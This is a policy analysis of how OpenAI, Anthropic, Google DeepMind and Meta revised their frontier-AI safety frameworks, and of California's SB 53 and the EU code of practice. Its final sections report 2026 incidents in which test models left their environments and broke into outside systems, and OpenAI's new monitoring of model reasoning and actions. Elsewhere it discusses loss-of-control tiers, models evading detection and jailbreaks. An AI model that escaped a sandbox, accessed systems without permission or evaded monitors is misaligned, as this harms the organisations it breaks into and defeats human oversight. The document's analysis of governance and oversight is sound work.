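Persuasion was one of four tracked risks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model was rated medium for persuasion if it could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece, high if it matched a person able to sway a whole country, and critical if it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if every tracked risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

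Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk on persuasion. A rating one level higher would have blocked a release unless safeguards brought the risk back down, and it is hard to see what those safeguards would have been. A company can block questions about dangerous viruses without most customers noticing, but a very persuasive model also uses that skill to write advertisements, sales emails and job applications, which many customers pay for.

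On 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing where AI-generated content comes from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the remaining measures: rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test for persuasion before a release, but would watch for misuse afterwards.

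Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and much vaguer than help with a weapon. That defence is fairly good, because whether a message changes people's votes depends on who sees it, how often, and whether they trust the sender, and a laboratory test captures little of that. Anthropic similarly said in May 2025 that it had left persuasion out of its own policy because it didn't yet understand the ability well enough.

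In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz traced the removal of persuasion to the rule that a tracked harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. He partly agreed with the rule, since people need less preparation for a harm they can fix once it starts. But he argued that persuasion may not be fixable, because the people it has worked on no longer want to fix it. This objection is strong for a model that can convince almost anyone of anything, but much weaker for the medium level OpenAI's models had reached. Mowshowitz also pointed out that Meta had proposed the rule first, and OpenAI acknowledges Meta's influence on its criteria. So OpenAI probably didn't invent the rule to drop persuasion, though it may have liked the result.

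### Autonomy rules weaken as models become more autonomous

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running automatically. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its preparations, but the safeguards no longer had to be in place. One week later, the company released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing.

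Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger so that it would have some threshold while it worked out what the threat was. It now believed that the abilities it had described did not require its ASL-3 safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, so it did not only reduce Anthropic's obligations. It also extended the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the faster schedule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

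By May 2025, a model reached Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint if it could complete a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic dropped the checkpoint in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was now proceeding on the assumption that its models were fully autonomous. Within 29 months, Anthropic had gone from treating autonomy as a reason for stronger safeguards, to treating it as a reason for more tests, to assuming its models had it.

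OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Under its 2023 framework, a model was critical if it could survive and copy itself "in the wild" with minimal instruction, get past existing security to steal its own weights, or do AI research without people, such as finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI could not develop such a model further unless safeguards lowered the risk.

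In version 2, OpenAI reclassified self-copying as a topic for research, saying that its account of the threat was not yet mature. It also raised the critical threshold for AI research to its present level, which is either an AI scientist better than any human or a fivefold speed-up. It explained why it had separated AI research from other forms of autonomy, but not why it had raised the threshold so much. Mowshowitz objected that autonomy was advancing quickly and that new tests that same week showed models getting close to copying themselves.

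Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed another loosening. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test versions of its models specially trained for each kind of misuse. In version 2 of its framework, it mentions such training only as an example of what it would do before publishing a model's weights. For other releases, it promises to test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad it had updated the framework at all.

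Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned Goldman and Kahn of a trend in which companies lower the priority of risks just as their models approach them. The changes on autonomy fit that description well. However, OpenAI tightened at least one threshold. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025, it has only had to do so in many well-defended critical systems, which a model would achieve much sooner. The second route to the critical level, carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, stayed the same.

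### Anthropic narrows its defences against insiders

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to show around the time of the launch that it could stop theft by some of its most skilled engineers.

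For biological weapons, Anthropic argued that a shared jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards, was more likely than theft to give many people access. For automated AI research, it said the danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

Misuse is more likely to come from a jailbreak than from stolen model weights. A jailbreak that works on almost any question can spread in a single post, and anyone with an account can use it, whereas someone who steals the weights needs inside access and then expensive hardware. But nobody can recall weights once an insider has published them, while a company can fix a jailbreak.

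Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that in a given year there is a 20% chance that such a jailbreak gets out and works for one month, and a 1% chance that an insider publishes the weights. On average, the jailbreak gives attackers 0.2 months of access (0.2 × 1), and the leak gives them 0.24 months over the following two years (0.01 × 24). The leak gives slightly more access even though it is 20 times less likely. In explaining the change, Anthropic compared how likely the two events were but didn't discuss how long each would last.

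Anthropic has since put threats from insiders back in its policy, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of models that automate research be able to stop even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive.

### Google DeepMind and Meta add risks

Google DeepMind added to its framework twice in 2025. In February it introduced an approach to models that might deceive their developers, and in September it added harmful manipulation, citing its own research on how AI systems manipulate people. The September addition came five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and two months before the launch of Gemini 3. Google, which has a popular chatbot and a very large advertising business, was taking on a rule about changing people's beliefs. The law may have played a part. The European Union's code of practice,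 published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and Google had already said it would sign the code when it made the September revision.

Google DeepMind's additions committed it to little at first. It called the manipulation threshold exploratory and promised only that it "may" monitor models for misalignment. But in April 2026 it attached duties to the misalignment rule, which is harder to explain as advertising. In its 2025 versions, it also dropped the 2024 framework's threshold for a model that could rent computers and run copies of itself on them.

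It is less clear whether a change in business strategy drove Meta's revision. Its February 2025 framework, written while it was publishing the weights of its Llama models, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, around the time it launched the closed model Muse Spark, Meta added loss of control, the risk that a model escapes oversight. This was the main addition, and the risk exists whether models are open or closed. Meta also kept separate rules for open releases. If the change of strategy had driven the revision, Meta would probably have cut those rules and rewritten the rest around the safeguards it gained by closing its models, such as monitoring and the power to withdraw a model.

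Meta also loosened one rule. In 2025 it promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical level if no safeguard would help. Now it may continue if it judges the catastrophic risks acceptable. This gives Meta more freedom to keep working on its most capable models, whether or not it releases them.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards because of a competitor. Anthropic's version dates from 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then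 lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and it remains in force while the company rewrites its framework. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system that has High or Critical ability but weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

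Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover the Critical level, but it concerns how strong the safeguards must be, and it applies only under certain conditions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions. Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He liked the duty to announce a change because it would draw attention to the reckless company, but he wanted OpenAI to name that company and wanted a trusted third party to compare the safeguards. Otherwise, two companies could each claim that the other was careless.

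Promising to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's does more to limit the damage than some critics acknowledged. If two companies both make this promise, neither can cause the other to weaken its safeguards, because neither may go below the other. But a third company with no such rule could still lead both to weaken theirs. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and the third company's scored 30, the other two could fall from 80 to 31. OpenAI would still have to judge that the overall risk wasn't rising meaningfully, but each of a series of small reductions might pass that test, as in the earlier example of risk creep.

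A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI has no specific duty to announce that this risk changed the group's judgment.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic gave competition as the main reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version, 3.0, drops the promise to pause, which Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had called "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

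Williams and Freund list other parts of the framework that Anthropic weakened or removed. Anthropic had required itself to secure models that greatly speed up AI research against the most capable states, but it turned this requirement into a recommendation to the industry. It removed a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior researcher, along with the duty to explain how it had made the risks of such a model acceptable. Without giving a reason, it also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic's models might now pass every cyber test it had, while Williams and Freund thought Anthropic might no longer expect these risks to be catastrophic.

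Anthropic kept its existing protections and added the threshold for sabotage, the Risk Reports and the Roadmap of safety goals. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier, so it had much more to lose from a pause than in 2023.

Anthropic defended the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society comes from all developers combined, so each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the careless companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

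It replaced the general promise with three promises that depend on competitors. In the first two rows of the table, "highly capable" means that a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
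| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could match it for about the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

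Mowshowitz noticed that the list leaves out the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He assumes that Anthropic would go ahead in that case. The first two promises also apply only when Anthropic can tell which situation it is in. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

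The rewrite makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, must both approve the report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. Mowshowitz welcomed this check but wanted it for any substantial increase in ability.

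### Would a pause by one company help?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change partly by arguing that the old policy rewarded the wrong behaviour. As Williams and Freund report his argument, a model that crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to conclude that its models hadn't crossed it. A company that can report a high risk without having to shut down its research may find it easier to be honest. Karnofsky also says that RAND's SL5, the highest level of security, isn't currently possible, so a promise that depended on reaching it would amount to a promise to stop.

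Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but grew more positive as they studied the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

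The case for going ahead depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2% if a careful company leads the field and 6% if a careless one does. If both race and each is equally likely to lead, the average risk is 4%. If the careful company pauses, the careless one leads and the risk rises to 6%, as Anthropic fears. But if the careless company takes more time over safety once nobody is close behind, and this halves its risk to 3%, the pause lowers the risk from 4% to 3%. Anthropic assumes that competitors would keep going much as before, which seems plausible while several companies are close to the frontier but isn't certain.

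Williams and Freund argue against the rewrite. Beyond the delay itself, they say, a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, since a company doesn't give up revenue lightly, and it might have pushed governments to act. A company that reports a high risk and then justifies a release won't have that effect. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. And they say that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

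Companies that measure their risk against one another's can also overlook the risk they create together. If three companies sold equally capable models, any one of which would allow a terrorist group to build a weapon, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the group would use one of the other two. Each company's marginal risk would be zero, even though the group could not build the weapon if all three withdrew their models. Anthropic's reports would at least have to acknowledge the combined risk, but no company would have to reduce it.

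Mowshowitz goes further and says that version 3.0 contains no real commitments. Anthropic promises strong arguments for safety but judges their strength itself, and no rule stops it from releasing a model first. Having dropped the promise, it may also stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. He adds that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not want to trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same.

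Anthropic has since addressed a few of these points. In April 2026 it added that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover. Later that month it let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. In May it lowered the harm required to meet its threshold for new biological weapons from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable with it, though a model now also has to replace a scarce specialist rather than just give significant help. In July it cut the group of employees who must see the complete reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, citing the need to protect sensitive information.

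The collective action problem is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a much weaker reason for promising so little in its place. Anthropic could have made other commitments without giving anyone else the lead. Williams and Freund suggest guaranteeing minimum staffing for its safety goals, or requiring board approval for every model above a certain level of ability.

### Pressure, learning or both

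| Change | Date | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turns self-copying into a checkpoint | October 2024 | Both |
| OpenAI drops persuasion | April 2025 | Both |
| OpenAI raises the critical level for AI research | April 2025 | Commercial pressure |
| OpenAI lowers one of its two critical tests for cyberattacks | April 2025 | Learning |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | April 2025 | Both |
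| Anthropic excludes more insiders | May 2025 | Commercial pressure |
| Google DeepMind adds misalignment | February 2025 | Learning |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation | September 2025 | Learning, the law or both |
| Anthropic gives up its promise to pause | February 2026 | Both |
| Anthropic drops cyberattacks | February 2026 | Unclear, since it gave no reason |
| Meta adds loss of control | April 2026 | Learning |
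| Meta replaces its promise to stop at the critical level | April 2026 | Commercial pressure |

Timing is the best evidence for commercial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI together revised their frameworks four times between October 2024 and May 2025, and three of the revisions came in the eight days before a major release. The exception was Anthropic's revision of March 2025, which mostly added detail, including a new threshold for models that help state weapons programmes. If each company had released a major model every two months, a revision on a random date would fall in the eight days before a release about 13% of the time (8 days out of 61), and at least three out of four would do so less than 1% of the time. The last figure understates the chance of coincidence, because the eight-day window was chosen after looking at the dates.

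Companies also have innocent reasons to revise their rules before a launch, since that is when they test the new model and find out which rules don't fit. This could explain the change on self-copying, where Anthropic admitted that its first threshold had been provisional and added another in the same revision. It explains the change on insiders less well, because Anthropic cited no new evidence about them and changed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

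Commercial and non-commercial motives could each explain OpenAI's decision on persuasion and Anthropic's decision on pausing. OpenAI had a reasonable argument about testing, but a higher rating could also have blocked one of its products. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds could discourage honest reporting, but the remedy it chose also removed the part of its policy that most threatened its business.

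## What companies cover when the law sets the list

AI developers used to choose for themselves which severe risks their frameworks covered. California and the European Union now have their own lists, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second document to meet them. If a risk appears only in a company's second document, the company left it out when it was free to choose.

### California, New York and the definition of catastrophe

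California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models must publish a framework if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The amount of computation is an imperfect guide to danger, since a company with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model below the limit.

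SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
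- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition has some odd results. It might exclude an attack on a power company if a hacker closely directs the model, because a person is supervising, yet it covers a billion-dollar fraud that a model runs by itself, because theft includes theft by false pretences. Political manipulation and automated AI research aren't on the list, though either could lead to something that is.

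The definition also has a rule on marginal risk, which excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot's advice on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives similar advice.

A large developer has to describe its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of unreleased model weights. It also has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It sends a summary of its internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through the state's public records law.

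California requires each company to follow its own framework but doesn't set the thresholds. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026.

The arrangement also rewards vague promises. Alder promised only to "consider appropriate measures", which it could hardly fail to do. The invented company Birch would clearly break its promise if it kept training after a model completed half of a list of self-copying tasks.

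Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, that would not automatically count, but it could if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

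New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that made it similar to SB 53. Under the terms announced at the signing, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the rules. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have had little reason to write separate documents for it.

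### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer keeps adding safeguards and reassessing it until it is acceptable.

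The code covers more than product launches. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises one measure under which signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write to meet the code. For each risk, the imagined company defines tiers of ability, describes the safeguards each tier needs, and estimates when its models may reach the higher tiers. At least one tier must be beyond what its current models can do.

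A model reaches METR's sample tier for AI research, which METR places under loss of control, if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. A governance board and an outside organisation must both approve a safety case before the company uses such a model internally. The code doesn't prescribe METR's figures, but they show that a developer can give the code's broad categories precise thresholds and responses.

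### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Microsoft uses the same title for its own policy. OpenAI's document serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident |
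| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers; the upper two closely match High and Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers; the upper two closely match High and Critical |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | Named, with research promised but no threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Named, with no threshold |
| AI research | High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control, with no figure for the speed of progress |
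| Misalignment | Under study, with safeguards required at High cyber ability | Three tiers under loss of control, mostly exploratory |
| Internal use | Covered by some security and misalignment rules | Covered "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight |
| Security of model weights | Listed controls for High models; no RAND level | Encryption, access limits, monitoring and staff screening; no RAND level |
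| Strongest response | Halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified | No deployment until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Weaker safeguards if a rival has them | Allowed under conditions | No such clause |

The legal document covers more risks and much smaller disasters, but it covers the added risks unevenly. OpenAI lists manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, but sets no tier for it. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand, and it made a similar argument when it dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework. In a note to its example, METR says developers should define a measurable tier for manipulation, so OpenAI's public text seems to fall short of what METR thinks the code expects.

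Similarly, OpenAI includes nuclear weapons in the category's name, but its thresholds describe only biological and chemical threats, for the same reasons as in the voluntary framework.

Loss of control is a more substantial addition. A model reaches the second tier if it handles complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems reading its written reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. The voluntary framework has no thresholds for this kind of stealth. But each tier combines skill with evasion, so it is unclear where OpenAI would put a model that matched an expert but was bad at evading detection. OpenAI warns that these tiers may change substantially, except where they concern self-improvement.

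The cyber tiers may already be out of date. The highest tier describes the same abilities as the Critical level, where OpenAI has since placed a model. If the code requires a tier beyond a company's current models, as METR assumes in its example, OpenAI now needs a fourth tier.

OpenAI doesn't tie specific safeguards to any tier. It promises measures "as appropriate" and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It implies that such a model might not be approved for further development either, but it doesn't repeat the explicit halt in the Preparedness Framework. The EU's regulators may see more detail, because the public document only summarises the European framework, whereas for California that document is the framework itself.

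This matters because California penalises a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework, while its strongest promise is in the other document. The Attorney General could perhaps still act if OpenAI broke its promise to halt, since SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That would be a harder case to make than a breach of the designated framework.

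OpenAI's coverage of internal use is also weak. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's statement of scope mentions only that one risk, and only in some cases. Misuse by an employee, such as designing a weapon with an unreleased model, would fit the law's wording better than OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's two documents

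Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic describes tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage and loss of control. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute also reported tiers for manipulation. The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks, manipulation, or nuclear and radiological weapons.

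When Anthropic wrote the compliance framework, its voluntary policy still provided for some assessment of cyberattacks and covered nuclear and radiological weapons. About two months later, Anthropic removed all of these risks from the voluntary policy, but the compliance framework still addressed them.

Anthropic says it separates its voluntary policy from its compliance documents to keep the policy focused on the worst risks, and also because the policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, while the compliance documents use statutory definitions. An attack that caused $2 billion in damage would be catastrophic under California law but would fall far short of what Anthropic means by the word.

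That explains much of the difference, though perhaps not all of it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to test for "catastrophic risks", among which it counted offensive cyber operations, even though its own policy sets no threshold for them. This fits its argument about competition, since a rule for every developer wouldn't put Anthropic at a disadvantage. But the proposal is less consistent with the idea that cyberattacks are too small to belong in a policy on catastrophe.

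When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards it gave up its promise to pause, openly and with an explanation. SB 53 requires about the same of a company that rewrites its legal framework. The company can drop a commitment as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

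Anthropic's legal framework sets thresholds, but its announcement describes the safeguards only in general terms and doesn't make clear whether reaching a tier obliges the company to do anything specific. SB 53 doesn't name automated AI research as a risk, but Anthropic and OpenAI each set a detailed threshold for it in their voluntary documents, which are more demanding on this risk than their legal ones.

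### Who signed the code, and what difference it made

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI (Euronews, 2025). It still has to comply with the AI Act, but must show this in some other way. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, companies outside the code don't get the legal certainty that signatories do.

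NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Magic are not on the Commission's list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. So seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison accepted the safety chapter.

Manipulation is the best risk for judging the code's influence, because companies disagree about it and SB 53 doesn't list it. Three of the seven signatories (Google, Microsoft and xAI) include it in their main frameworks, compared with one of the five companies that didn't sign (NVIDIA). OpenAI and Anthropic cover it in their legal documents, which brings the signatories' total to five. The other two signatories, Amazon and Cohere, don't cover it, according to METR's December 2025 comparison. Cohere may have had no reason to act on the code's safety chapter, which is aimed at developers of the most advanced models.

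The list has had much less influence on what companies promise to do about risks than on which risks they name. Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation and requires a response when a model reaches it. OpenAI names manipulation as a risk but sets no threshold, and xAI names it without describing any measures. All three companies have popular chatbots, so the type of product doesn't explain the difference.

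Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have split their policies into voluntary and legal documents as OpenAI and Anthropic did, so it's harder to tell what they would cover without the law. xAI's four risk areas match the code's exactly. Meta added loss of control to its framework three months after SB 53 took effect, and a model that evades control is one of the dangers the California law lists. Meta's tests go well beyond what SB 53 requires, so it probably learned something about the risk, but the law may have prompted the addition or affected its timing.

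### How SB 53 is working

There is little evidence so far. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 10 November, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. According to the report, risks that had been hypothetical became documented incidents during the law's first year, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

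California still has to settle basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They still regard the law as a critical first step and report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

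Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves.

SB 53's "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect staff who report violations and requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Better public evidence may come after 1 January 2027, when the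 Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

### Europe's first cases and the research exemption

The European Commission has had power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reported that the Commission can demand evaluations, restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global revenue. Three percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

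The first cases concern models that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer while under test at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

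On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, and it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents, because both happened during tests. On that reading, a developer could assess every risk in the code before a release and still face no European penalty for what the model did during testing.

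Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they never released it. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the company's incident. If staff relied on such a model for everyday work, the company had arguably put it into service. A model that also helped to build commercial products would not exist solely for science. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

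Whether the exemption applies therefore depends largely on what each model was doing at the time and what else the company used it for. If it does apply, California will have the clearer rule, because SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but only Europe will have a fine large enough to matter to either company.

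## What companies did when a risk became real

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The companies had to decide how much research time, computing power and revenue to give up in response. Those decisions added to the evidence about which risks they took seriously, which had until then come mostly from their documents.

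### OpenAI stops part of its training

OpenAI first stopped its strongest research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon let them run code in a more limited way, then checked the remaining tasks one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that date while engineers studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

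OpenAI also began to watch its models more closely. Its monitoring had focused on the uses it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs and other tasks in which models used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

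The monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power OpenAI needs to run the models it covers. If a company used 100 units to run models and monitored 60 of them, the monitoring would use about 12 units. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* cites a spokesperson who said OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers. The money presumably has to come from profits or other research, at least at first.

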